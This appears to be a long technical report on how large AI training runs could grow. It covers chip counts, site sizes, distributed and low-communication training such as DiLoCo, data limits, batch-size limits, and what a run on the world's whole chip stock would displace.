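It also seems to be growing. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued after Grok 4, the largest run would have passed 3 × 10^27 FLOP by the autumn of 2026, more than three times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Developers may have done bigger runs without disclosing them, and Epoch AI notes that data on closed models has been scarce since early 2025. But public evidence suggests that OpenAI's runs have grown more slowly than its computing power, which roughly quadrupled in 2025.

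### Why developers leave the headroom unused

A giant run would take chips away from paying customers and from experiments. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs in early 2025 and calculated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. The run would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which Josh You said "would be pretty irresponsible".

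Developers also need the experiments to know what to scale up. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this was because the new kind of post-training gave better returns than more pretraining, but OpenAI didn't yet know how to use it at GPT-4.5's scale. Learning how would have taken more experiments and more high-quality training problems, and rivals were catching up with OpenAI, especially in coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Its total R&D spending on compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

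Another possible reason is that larger pretraining runs had disappointed. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) found that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, the largest pretraining runs it knew of in May 2025, did not seem qualitatively much better than models with far less training. Most reports attributed this to a shortage of good text. Redwood Research pointed out that the evidence would look the same if there were enough good text but training on more of it helped little. GPT-4.5 may also have looked worse than it was because OpenAI had probably not given it very effective reinforcement learning.

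A larger model also costs more to run each time someone uses it. Epoch AI is unsure how much this influenced OpenAI, because OpenAI could have trained a smaller model to imitate a large one. Better methods have also reduced the need for big training runs. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on its pace, but it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

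Some of these reasons are temporary. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale post-training, and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. The New York Times figure suggests that it did. Developers have also acquired more chips, so a run of a given size ties up a smaller share of them. The 10^27 FLOP run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips in early 2025, but only an eighth of its computing power by the end of that year.

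## How many chips can work on one run?

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on that many. The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwells, so 100,000 of them equal about 253,000 H100e. At 30% utilization, they would need 69 days to do the 9 × 10^26 FLOP that the New York Times reported, so the reported chip count and compute are consistent.

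This was about 1% of the AI computing power running worldwide in mid-2026. A developer who wanted to use far more would have to keep all the chips exchanging results, which gets harder with more chips and longer distances between them.

### How developers divide a run

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that the software uses to adjust each parameter. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so chips can't work on different steps at the same time, and developers have to divide the work within each step among the chips.

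Large models don't fit on one chip, so they also have to be split across several. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, including the gradient and some running averages. For a model with one trillion parameters, this comes to 16 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 200 H100s.

Developers combine several ways of dividing the work. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the traffic that each one creates:

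| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the whole model, and part of the batch | Gradients for every parameter, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A part of each large matrix | Partial results, several times in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers of the model | Intermediate results, passed from one group of layers to the next and back |
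| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Intermediate results for each token, sent to the chips with the right experts and back |

Tensor and expert parallelism need the fastest links, so developers try to keep them inside a rack. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater data centers, where the 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second. Between racks, each GPU gets 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second, less than a tenth as much.

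A developer with 100,000 GPUs could put each copy of a model on 16 such racks, or 1,152 GPUs. Tensor and expert parallelism would divide the work inside the racks, and pipeline parallelism would divide it between them. The developer could run about 87 copies, which would exchange gradients once per step. To use more chips, the developer would mostly add copies.

### Why larger runs lose more time

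In ordinary training, every copy of the model must finish its part of a step before any can start the next. A step can involve many millions of data transfers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), and one late transfer can leave GPUs across the job idle.

Broken hardware causes longer delays, and with more chips something breaks more often. If each chip interrupts the run once a year on average, the time between interruptions is a year divided by the number of chips:

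- 100,000 chips: about 5 minutes
- 1.2 million chips: about 26 seconds

Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated the effect of this failure rate on goodput, the share of the chips' time that goes into useful training steps. They compared a run that stops for every failure, one that quickly drops the failed chips and continues, and one made up of eight groups that never wait for each other:

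| Setup | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synchronized group, stops for failures | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One synchronized group, drops failed chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| Eight independent groups | 98% | 94% | 80% |

If a run reaches 35% of peak speed while working and its goodput is 88%, its overall utilization is 31%. At 40% goodput, its utilization would be 14%.

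These percentages depend on the assumed failure rate, which Douillard and colleagues call aggressive. They simulated failures among up to 2.4 million chips but used only thousands of real chips. If each chip failed once every four years instead, a run on 600,000 chips would be interrupted as often as the table's run on 150,000, and its goodput would be roughly 88% instead of 69%.

Better networks can also prevent many failures from stopping a run. OpenAI and five hardware and cloud companies developed a protocol, MRC, that splits each transfer across hundreds of paths and avoids a broken path within microseconds. Conventional networks could take seconds or tens of seconds to do this. During training on the new network, OpenAI has seen several links drop out each minute with no measurable effect on pretraining. It also rebooted four switches during a run. Before MRC, the failure of one link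 between a GPU and its nearest switch would have ended the job.

The same work made it cheaper to connect many chips. A network switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second can instead provide 512 ports at 100 gigabits. In a network with two layers of switches, each lower switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for the upper layer:

- With 64 ports: 64 × 32 ≈ 2,000 GPUs
- With 512 ports: 512 × 256 ≈ 131,000 GPUs

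Each GPU then connects to eight such networks at once to get its full 800 gigabits. The larger network can connect about 330,000 H100e of Blackwell chips. Developers can connect more chips by adding network layers, but this costs more and adds parts that can fail. Microsoft says Fairwater's design can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs in a single network.

Synchronized chips also strain the power supply, because their power use rises when they all calculate and falls when they all wait. Microsoft's remedies for these swings are to run extra work during the waits, limit the GPUs' power and store energy on site.

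### The largest sites

Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it grows 3.3-fold a year, somewhat faster than the world's stock.

| Date | Largest site | Million H100e | Share of the world's sold stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 0.10 | 2.0% |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 0.30 | 2.5% |
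| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 0.76 | 2.6% |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.11 | 3.6% |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.48 | about 3% |

Epoch AI expects its estimates for the record holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure about 80% of the time. The June figure for Colossus 2 is firmer than most because SpaceX disclosed the chips in its stock market filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 110,000 GB200s, then 110,000 GB300s, then at least 220,000 more GB300s, for a total of 1.11 million H100e, and projected 1.82 million for early 2027. In Epoch AI's latest snapshot, the site has already reached 1.48 million, and Stargate Abilene is second with 1.02 million.

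No known run has used all of a site this size. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one site even if no network joins them, and warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that owners can divide a site among many jobs.

GPT-6 Astra's run may have come close, however. Abilene was the only Stargate site in Texas with chips running at the time, and Epoch AI estimates that it had about 250,000 H100e until late May 2026 and 510,000 afterwards. A run on 100,000 Blackwells would have used the whole site before the expansion, or half of it afterwards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September that there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for OpenAI's next work. That would be about 1.01 million H100e, almost exactly what Epoch AI now estimates for Abilene.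 OpenAI could therefore soon have four times as many chips for a run at a single site as it used for Astra.

Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight site could reach 2.0 million H100e in October 2027, and sites in Cedar Rapids and at Meta's Hyperion campus could each reach about 3.5 million or more around the end of that year. Until then, a run on more than about 2 million H100e would need more than one site.

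### Joining sites with fast links

Data parallelism suits long distances best because each site can hold complete copies of the model and exchange gradients only once per step. *PowerScale* (2026), a paper on training across distant data centers, argues that splitting the model's layers between sites would be inefficient and fragile on an ordinary long-distance network.

Suppose that two sites train a model with one trillion parameters. If each number in the gradient has 16 bits, each site must send the other 16 trillion bits. Suppose also that the chips need 10 seconds to compute a step, and that they stop computing during the exchange:

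| Link between the sites | Time to exchange gradients | Time lost if they exchange every step | Time lost if they exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 99.7% | 39% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 62% | 0.3% |
| 51 terabits per second | 0.3 seconds | 3% | under 0.01% |

A single pair of optical fibers can carry 51 terabits per second if it has 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each. Companies can therefore train synchronously across distant sites if they have their own fiber. Distance adds little delay, because a signal in fiber takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers.

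Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger case, in which new data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States would have 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million GB200s in total. These chips would equal about 9.4 million H100e, close to a third of the world's sold stock in mid-2026. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and use 4 trillion of them for each token.

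Each step would take about 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI wanted the exchange to take less than a quarter of a second, so that it would lengthen training by 5% at most:

- Size of the gradients: 72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bits
- Sending time at 6,000 terabits per second: about 0.19 seconds
- Travel time through 4,800 kilometers of fiber: 0.024 seconds
- Total: about 0.22 seconds

Each link would need about 120 fiber pairs and carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Yet the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI concludes that the run is technically feasible, though it expects developers to prefer large single sites while they can get enough power for them.

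The calculation is strong evidence that bandwidth need not prevent a very large run. It is less informative about failures, because Epoch AI assumes that developers have already solved the problems of coordinating chips within each site. In the simulation by Douillard and colleagues, a synchronized run on 2.4 million chips loses 60% of its time even if it drops failed chips quickly. With 3.7 million chips, the loss would be larger. If each chip failed only once every four years, the loss would still be roughly 40%. Unless chips become much more reliable, a run on this scale would probably need groups of chips that can keep training when other groups stop.

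Existing sites are also harder to use than the ones in this plan because their owners would have to lay or lease fiber between them, which takes permits and construction. At about $60,000 per kilometer, the fiber would cost little compared with the chips.

Google has the most practical experience training models across multiple data centers. It disclosed in 2023 that it had trained Gemini this way (*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, 2026). Epoch AI reports that Google used data parallelism across several nearby buildings for Gemini 2.5, and that Nvidia has tested a similar method by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

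SemiAnalysis has suggested that Google could link its campuses in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train one model. The campuses that Epoch AI tracks in each of these regions had about half a million H100e in mid-2026. Together they had nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2.

Microsoft has built a link of this kind between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. The company says its dedicated network will let distant sites work on the same training job. Mark Russinovich, Azure's technology chief, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", as quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

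The announcement describes a network but doesn't mention any model trained across both sites. Epoch AI estimates that Atlanta has 0.77 million H100e and Wisconsin has about 0.45 million, so even together they have less computing power than Colossus 2.

### Training with rare exchanges

Developers can manage with much slower links if the sites exchange results only once every few hundred steps. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023:

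- Every site starts with the same parameters.
- Each site trains its own copy on different data, without contacting the others, for perhaps 100 to 500 steps.
- The sites then compare their new parameters with the old ones and average the changes.
- An "outer optimizer" uses this average to update the shared parameters, and every site continues from there.

In symbols, if θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round, θ_m for those at site *m* at the end, and *M* for the number of sites, the average change is

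$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m)$$

The outer optimizer treats Δ like an ordinary gradient. It also keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, which gives a much better model than simply averaging the parameters.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges the parameters one piece at a time while the chips keep working, and it uses 4-bit numbers for the exchange. Together, these changes cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

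But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the final model may be worse than one from a synchronized run with the same compute. In the experiments that Epoch AI reviews, models were only slightly worse with exchanges every 500 steps, but the gap grew with the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight had about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the gap keeps growing at the same rate, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute to match a synchronized run.

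The same relationship gives a penalty of about 1.15-fold for two sites and 1.37-fold for five. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's latest snapshot have 4.85 million H100e, roughly a tenth of the sold stock:

- Computing power: 1.48 + 1.02 + 0.82 + 0.77 + 0.77 ≈ 4.85 million H100e
- After the penalty: 4.85 million ÷ 1.37 ≈ 3.5 million H100e

Joining them would therefore provide about 2.4 times as much useful computing power as Colossus 2 alone. This is only a technical estimate. Five different companies own the sites, and one site, New Carlisle, uses Amazon's own chips.

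The penalty could be smaller. Douillard and colleagues tested a method, Decoupled DiLoCo, that lets each group of chips train at its own pace. A coordinating program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends the result back. If a group fails, the others keep training. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained on eight groups of chips did as well on benchmarks as ordinarily trained models.

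*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over real long-distance links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronized training would have been over such links. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1% accuracy on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. In a separate simulation with eight data centers, the method reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second.

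All of these runs are far smaller than frontier runs. In the team's main test of failures, a model with 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's run used 30,000 times as much compute. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but their evidence stops at 9 billion parameters.

Runs over the public internet have been somewhat larger. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across three continents using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The sites alternated between about 38 minutes of independent work and 7 minutes of exchanging results, so they lost about 16% of their time. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as one trained centrally in the same period with a similar amount of compute.

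As of December 2025, the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, at most about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI thinks these projects could technically reach frontier scale but are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Hyperscalers wouldn't face this shortage because they already have the chips.

Researchers in 2026 have mostly tried to reduce the time chips still spend waiting. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* splits each exchange into a part that can happen during training and a part that has to interrupt it. In tests on models with up to a billion parameters, this kept chips considerably busier than DiLoCo did, with similar training progress. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* proposes putting specialized chips in the network to combine updates as they travel between sites.

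*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) measured how long exchanges took on LUMI, a European supercomputer. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, communication took 90 to 99 seconds per round, even though the number of steps between exchanges varied twentyfold. Because the time per exchange depends on the size of the model, sites that exchange a tenth as often spend about a tenth as much time on it. The worked example above relies on this relationship.

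Judging from these experiments, the penalty for using a handful of large sites is probably between zero and 50%. However, nobody has published a test close to frontier scale, so a developer would take a considerable risk by making its largest run the first such test.

### Different kinds of chips

Combining Nvidia's GPUs with TPUs, Trainiums or Ascends in one pretraining run is difficult even if the chips stand next to each other.

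One problem is that chips may differ in speed. If half the chips in a synchronized run are twice as fast as the others, but every chip gets an equal share of the batch, the fast chips spend half their time waiting and the run loses a third of its potential speed. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* reports this kind of stalling on mixed hardware and shows that developers can reduce it by giving faster chips more of each batch.

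Differences between makers are harder to deal with. Each maker's chips need their own software, and engineers spend a lot of time tuning a model to run well on each kind. The fastest links generally connect only chips from the same maker, so splitting one copy of a model between Nvidia GPUs and TPUs is impractical. The chips may also round numbers slightly differently, so copies of the same model can give slightly different results.

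A developer could still put complete copies on different kinds of chips, because these copies need to exchange only gradients or parameters, and an ordinary network can carry those. Google has tested an easier version of this with two generations of its own TPUs. The slowest of eight groups trailed the fastest by 18%, and Douillard and colleagues added another 10% of random variation. They compared three ways of combining the results:

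| When the coordinator combines results | Goodput | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight groups report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one group reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one reports, plus a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With the short wait, the chips lost no time and the model was about as good as the one from the synchronized run. But the model had only 2 billion parameters, and both generations of TPU use Google's software.

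Google also tested whether a run could borrow chips when their owners didn't need them, for example at night. It simulated a run with four permanent groups of chips that could sometimes expand to 16. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the original time, while ordinary data parallelism took 80%. When it borrowed less computing power, ordinary data parallelism was slower than with no borrowed chips, because every change in the number of chips interrupted the run.

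The difficulty of mixing chips affects some developers more than others. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's chips, so it could in principle use most of its computing power in one pretraining run. Anthropic's computing power is divided among Trainiums, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Trainium2s provided about half of its 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a pretraining run on one kind of chip could have used only about half of the total. But Anthropic already runs its models on all three kinds, which removes part of the software problem.

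### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread

A site that generates attempts at problems for reinforcement learning needs an up-to-date copy of the model, but it has no gradients to exchange with other sites. It sends back only the text of the attempts and perhaps a probability for each token.

Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, sending the trillion-parameter model to another site as 8-bit numbers takes 80 seconds. Returning a billion generated tokens, at 8 bytes each, takes less than a second. The site can keep generating without the newest parameters, because developers can train on attempts from a version of the model that is 2 to 5 steps old.

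Mixing chips is easier too. Each site can use whatever chips run the model well, including older ones and those like Nvidia's H20 that have slow arithmetic but fast memory. Engineers still have to make sure the model behaves nearly the same on every kind of chip.

Prime Intellect demonstrated the approach with INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run on a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 computers or groups of computers generated attempts for it over the internet. The run discarded any set of attempts whose scores were all the same, because the model could not learn from comparing them. This increased the amount of generation needed, and generation used four times as much computing power as training. Prime Intellect ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at a central site, which suggests that spreading out the work is possible but not in itself an advantage.

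INTELLECT-2's ratio of chips generating attempts to chips training was about four to one. At that ratio, a developer training on about 250,000 H100e, as many as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, could use another million at other sites to generate attempts. These extra chips would help only with reinforcement learning.

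## What is the largest run the stock could support?

In 100 days, one H100e does about 6.0 × 10^21 FLOP of useful training if it reaches 35% of its 8-bit peak:

- 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.98 × 10^21 FLOP

Multiplying this by a number of H100e gives the largest run those chips could do if arithmetic speed were the only limit. The table shows that run for one site, one developer, the largest owner of chips and the whole world. It compares each with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, and with 10^26 FLOP, which most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below.

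| Chips in the run | Million H100e | FLOP in 100 days, 8-bit | Multiple of 5 × 10^26 | Multiple of 10^26 | FLOP in 100 days, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, mid-2026 | 1.1 | 6.6 × 10^27 | 13 | 66 | 3.3 × 10^27 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.48 | 8.9 × 10^27 | 18 | 89 | 4.4 × 10^27 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 21 | 104 | 5.2 × 10^27 |
| OpenAI, end of 2026 | 5.2 | 3.1 × 10^28 | 62 | 310 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
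| Google, end of 2025 | 5.0 | 3.0 × 10^28 | 60 | 300 | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| Google, end of 2026 | 10 | 6.0 × 10^28 | 120 | 600 | 3.0 × 10^28 |
| World, sold by mid-2026 | 31 | 1.9 × 10^29 | 370 | 1,900 | 9.3 × 10^28 |
| World, running at the end of 2026 | 39 | 2.3 × 10^29 | 470 | 2,300 | 1.2 × 10^29 |

If GPT-6 Astra took 9 × 10^26 FLOP, as the New York Times figures suggest, each multiple of the largest run so far is a little more than half the figure in the fourth column.

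The figures for the end of 2026 are rougher than the others. The figure of 5.2 million H100e for OpenAI is based on the assumption that its capacity triples along with its spending. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by then. That would mean its capacity grows roughly fourfold, to about 7 million H100e, which could support a run of 4.2 × 10^28 FLOP.

The figure of 10 million H100e for Google is based on the assumption that it still has a quarter of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs alone came to almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Broadcom shipped about 3 million H100e more in the second and third quarters of 2026. Adding the first quarter's TPUs and more than a million H100e of Nvidia chips brings the total close to 10 million, although some of the new TPUs may belong to other companies.

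Training in 16-bit arithmetic halves every figure, as the last column shows. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the limits of scaling, estimates that there will be 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at the Abilene site in 2026, enough for a 16-bit run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. As a check on that column, the method used here gives 3.0 to 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP for the same chips.

Utilization matters less than the number format, at least for the smaller runs. If utilization were 30% instead of 35%, the figure in every row would be a seventh lower.

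### How long a run is worth continuing

A developer could double any of these figures by training for 200 days instead of 100. Training for three years would multiply them by eleven, but the model would probably be out of date before it was finished.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where the balance lies. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting early gives the run more time, while starting late gives it better chips and better methods. If chips and methods together improve at a rate *g*, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the improvement outweighs the lost time. The two effects balance when the run's length is

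$$L = \frac{1}{g_{\text{hardware}} + g_{\text{methods}}}$$

Here each *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement. Epoch AI has since updated the inputs. It estimates that chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, and that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold:

- Hardware: ln 1.35 ≈ 0.30
- Methods: ln 3 ≈ 1.10
- Best length: 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

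Epoch AI's range for the maximum length of a training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The estimate depends most on the rate of progress in methods. With hardware progress alone, the 2022 calculation gave 3.6 years.

By the same formula, a 100-day run delivers about 71% as much effective compute per dollar as a run of the optimal 8.6 months that ends on the same day. A one-year run delivers 94%, and a two-year run delivers 46%.

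Developers can add new chips partway through a run, so growing budgets are not a strong reason to wait. Changing the method partway through is harder. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a version of the model in which developers can upgrade their chips during the run but not their methods. With the older growth rates, the best run length in this version is 10.2 months.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, another forum post, challenges the model by testing it against real runs. A reply included in the post concedes that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The reply still defends a limit of about a year while chips and methods keep improving at recent rates. The model also fits poorly when a developer rents a small part of a large cloud, because the developer can wait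 and then rent far more chips for a short time. This is no longer possible once a run needs most of the available chips.

Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027. An 8.6-month run would allow 2.6 times the compute shown in each row of the table. The world's 31 million H100e could do 4.9 × 10^29 FLOP in that time, but their owners would have to stop using them for anything else for most of a year.

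### How much text the runs would need

A larger run also needs more data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use the common "Chinchilla" rule, named after a 2022 set of experiments. It holds that a model makes the best use of a given amount of compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Combined with the six operations per parameter and token, this gives

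$$\text{compute} = 6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

where *N* is the number of parameters. For a run of 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP, *N* is about 7.4 trillion and the text comes to 148 trillion tokens. Because the text grows only with the square root of compute, the world run takes 28 times as much compute but needs only about five times as much text.

Epoch AI has estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist, and projected that developers would run out between 2026 and 2032.

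| Run | Parameters (trillion) | Tokens (trillion) | Share of the 300 trillion available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 1.1 million H100e | 7.4 | 150 | 50% |
| OpenAI, 5.2 million H100e | 16 | 320 | 107% |
| Google, 10 million H100e | 22 | 450 | 150% |
| World, 31 million H100e | 39 | 790 | 260% |

A run that used all the available text exactly once would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Text therefore doesn't limit a run at a single site today, provided the developer can obtain about half of all existing text. That would be difficult, because some of the text is private or under copyright.

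Mixture-of-experts models may need more text than the table shows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that such a model needs 20 tokens per parameter, though it uses only some of its parameters to process each token. If one parameter in eight is active, the single-site run would need about 420 trillion tokens and the world run 2,200 trillion. They point out that nobody has settled whether the 20-token rule applies to these models.

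Developers could get around a shortage of text by training on the same text more than once. Three passes would provide more than enough tokens for the world run in the table, but a model learns less from repeated text than from new text, and the benefit shrinks with each pass. Developers could also train a larger model on the text they have. Training a model with about 100 trillion parameters on 300 trillion tokens would use all of the world run's compute, but the model would improve less per FLOP and cost much more to run afterwards.

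Another option is synthetic text, which existing models write. Sevilla estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of all AI computing power, could together generate between 500 million tokens a second (with very long prompts) and 20 billion, using an open model with a trillion parameters. At those speeds, they could produce the 490 trillion tokens that the world run lacks in seven hours to eleven days. Quality is a harder problem than quantity, because text that only restates what the first model learned may not teach the next one much.

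Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text but needs a large supply of problems whose answers a computer can score. It also uses chips less efficiently. If half the chips in the worldwide run did reinforcement learning at 15% utilization and the other half did pretraining at 35%, total compute would fall from 1.9 × 10^29 to 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP, and the pretraining would still need about 560 trillion tokens.

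These methods make the data limit soft. Developers could still use more than about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, but they would have less reason to expect the usual improvement from the extra compute.

### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Training steps have to run one after another, so a developer who wants to use more chips has to process a larger batch of text in each step, and increasing the batch helps only up to a certain size.

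The text in a batch is a sample, so the gradient it produces is a noisy estimate of how best to adjust the parameters. A larger batch reduces the noise. Once the estimate is good enough, further precision is worth little, and the size at which this happens is called the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote an approximation for the progress that one step makes:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{\text{maximum progress}}{1 + b_{\text{crit}}/b}$$

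Here *b* is the batch size and *b*_crit the critical batch size. When the two are equal, a step makes half of the maximum progress. Doubling the batch from there doubles the arithmetic but increases progress by only a third, to 67% of the maximum.

With batches of 4 million tokens, the size that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume, the single-site run would take 37 million steps. Each step would have to finish in 0.23 seconds for the run to end in 100 days. The world run would take about 200 million steps of 0.044 seconds each.

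Latency sets a minimum for the length of a step. Even with unlimited chips, one matrix multiplication and the exchange of its results take about 9 microseconds. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each of 100 layers needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back:

- 100 layers × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds per step

Each step of the world run would take about twelve times as long as this, so latency doesn't rule out the run. The absolute limit for a three-month run is roughly 2 or 3 × 10^31 FLOP, more than a hundred times what the world's chips could do in that time.

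Moving data becomes a problem much sooner. An H100 can do about 299 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it needs to multiply matrices at least about 900 numbers wide. When a developer divides the same step among more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece and spends more time waiting for memory and other chips.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this for three-month runs on H100s. They found that utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a run exceeds 2 × 10^28 FLOP for ordinary "dense" models, or 7 × 10^28 FLOP for mixtures of experts. The single-site runs are below both thresholds. OpenAI's run on its chips at the end of 2026 is between the two, and Google's is just below the higher one. The world run is well above both.

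Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that, past the threshold, utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. By that rule, a run on the world's whole stock would have roughly half the utilization of a run at the threshold if the model were dense, and about three-quarters if it were a mixture of experts. That would reduce the run from 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP to around 10^29, without accounting for broken chips, which the simulation leaves out.

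These thresholds are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, mainly because nobody outside the frontier developers knows how the critical batch size grows. The largest possible run rises with the square of the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a thousandfold larger run can use batches about three times as large. Experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek suggested that it could use batches ten times as large, which would raise the threshold for dense models from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic.

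Better hardware would also raise the threshold. The simulation linked H100s in groups of eight, while developers now buy Blackwells in racks of 72 with fast links. If links of that kind could join every H100 in the run, the threshold would be 4 × 10^29 FLOP for dense models, above anything in the table. But link speed has to improve as much as arithmetic speed for the threshold to rise. The H100's threshold for dense models is slightly lower than that of the older A100, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because its arithmetic improved more than its links did.

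### What would have to stop

Nearly all of these chips are already in use. The table gives the rental value of 100 days of computing at $2 per H100e-hour and what the chips' users would have to give up.

| Run | Rental value | What would stop for 100 days | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, 1.0 million H100e | $5 billion | About two-fifths of OpenAI's research computing | OpenAI |
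| OpenAI, 5.2 million | $25 billion | ChatGPT and all of OpenAI's experiments | OpenAI |
| Google, 10 million | $48 billion | Gemini, the AI behind search and advertising, and cloud customers' work | Google, by breaking its contracts |
| World, 31 million | $149 billion | Almost every AI service and experiment | No single company or government |

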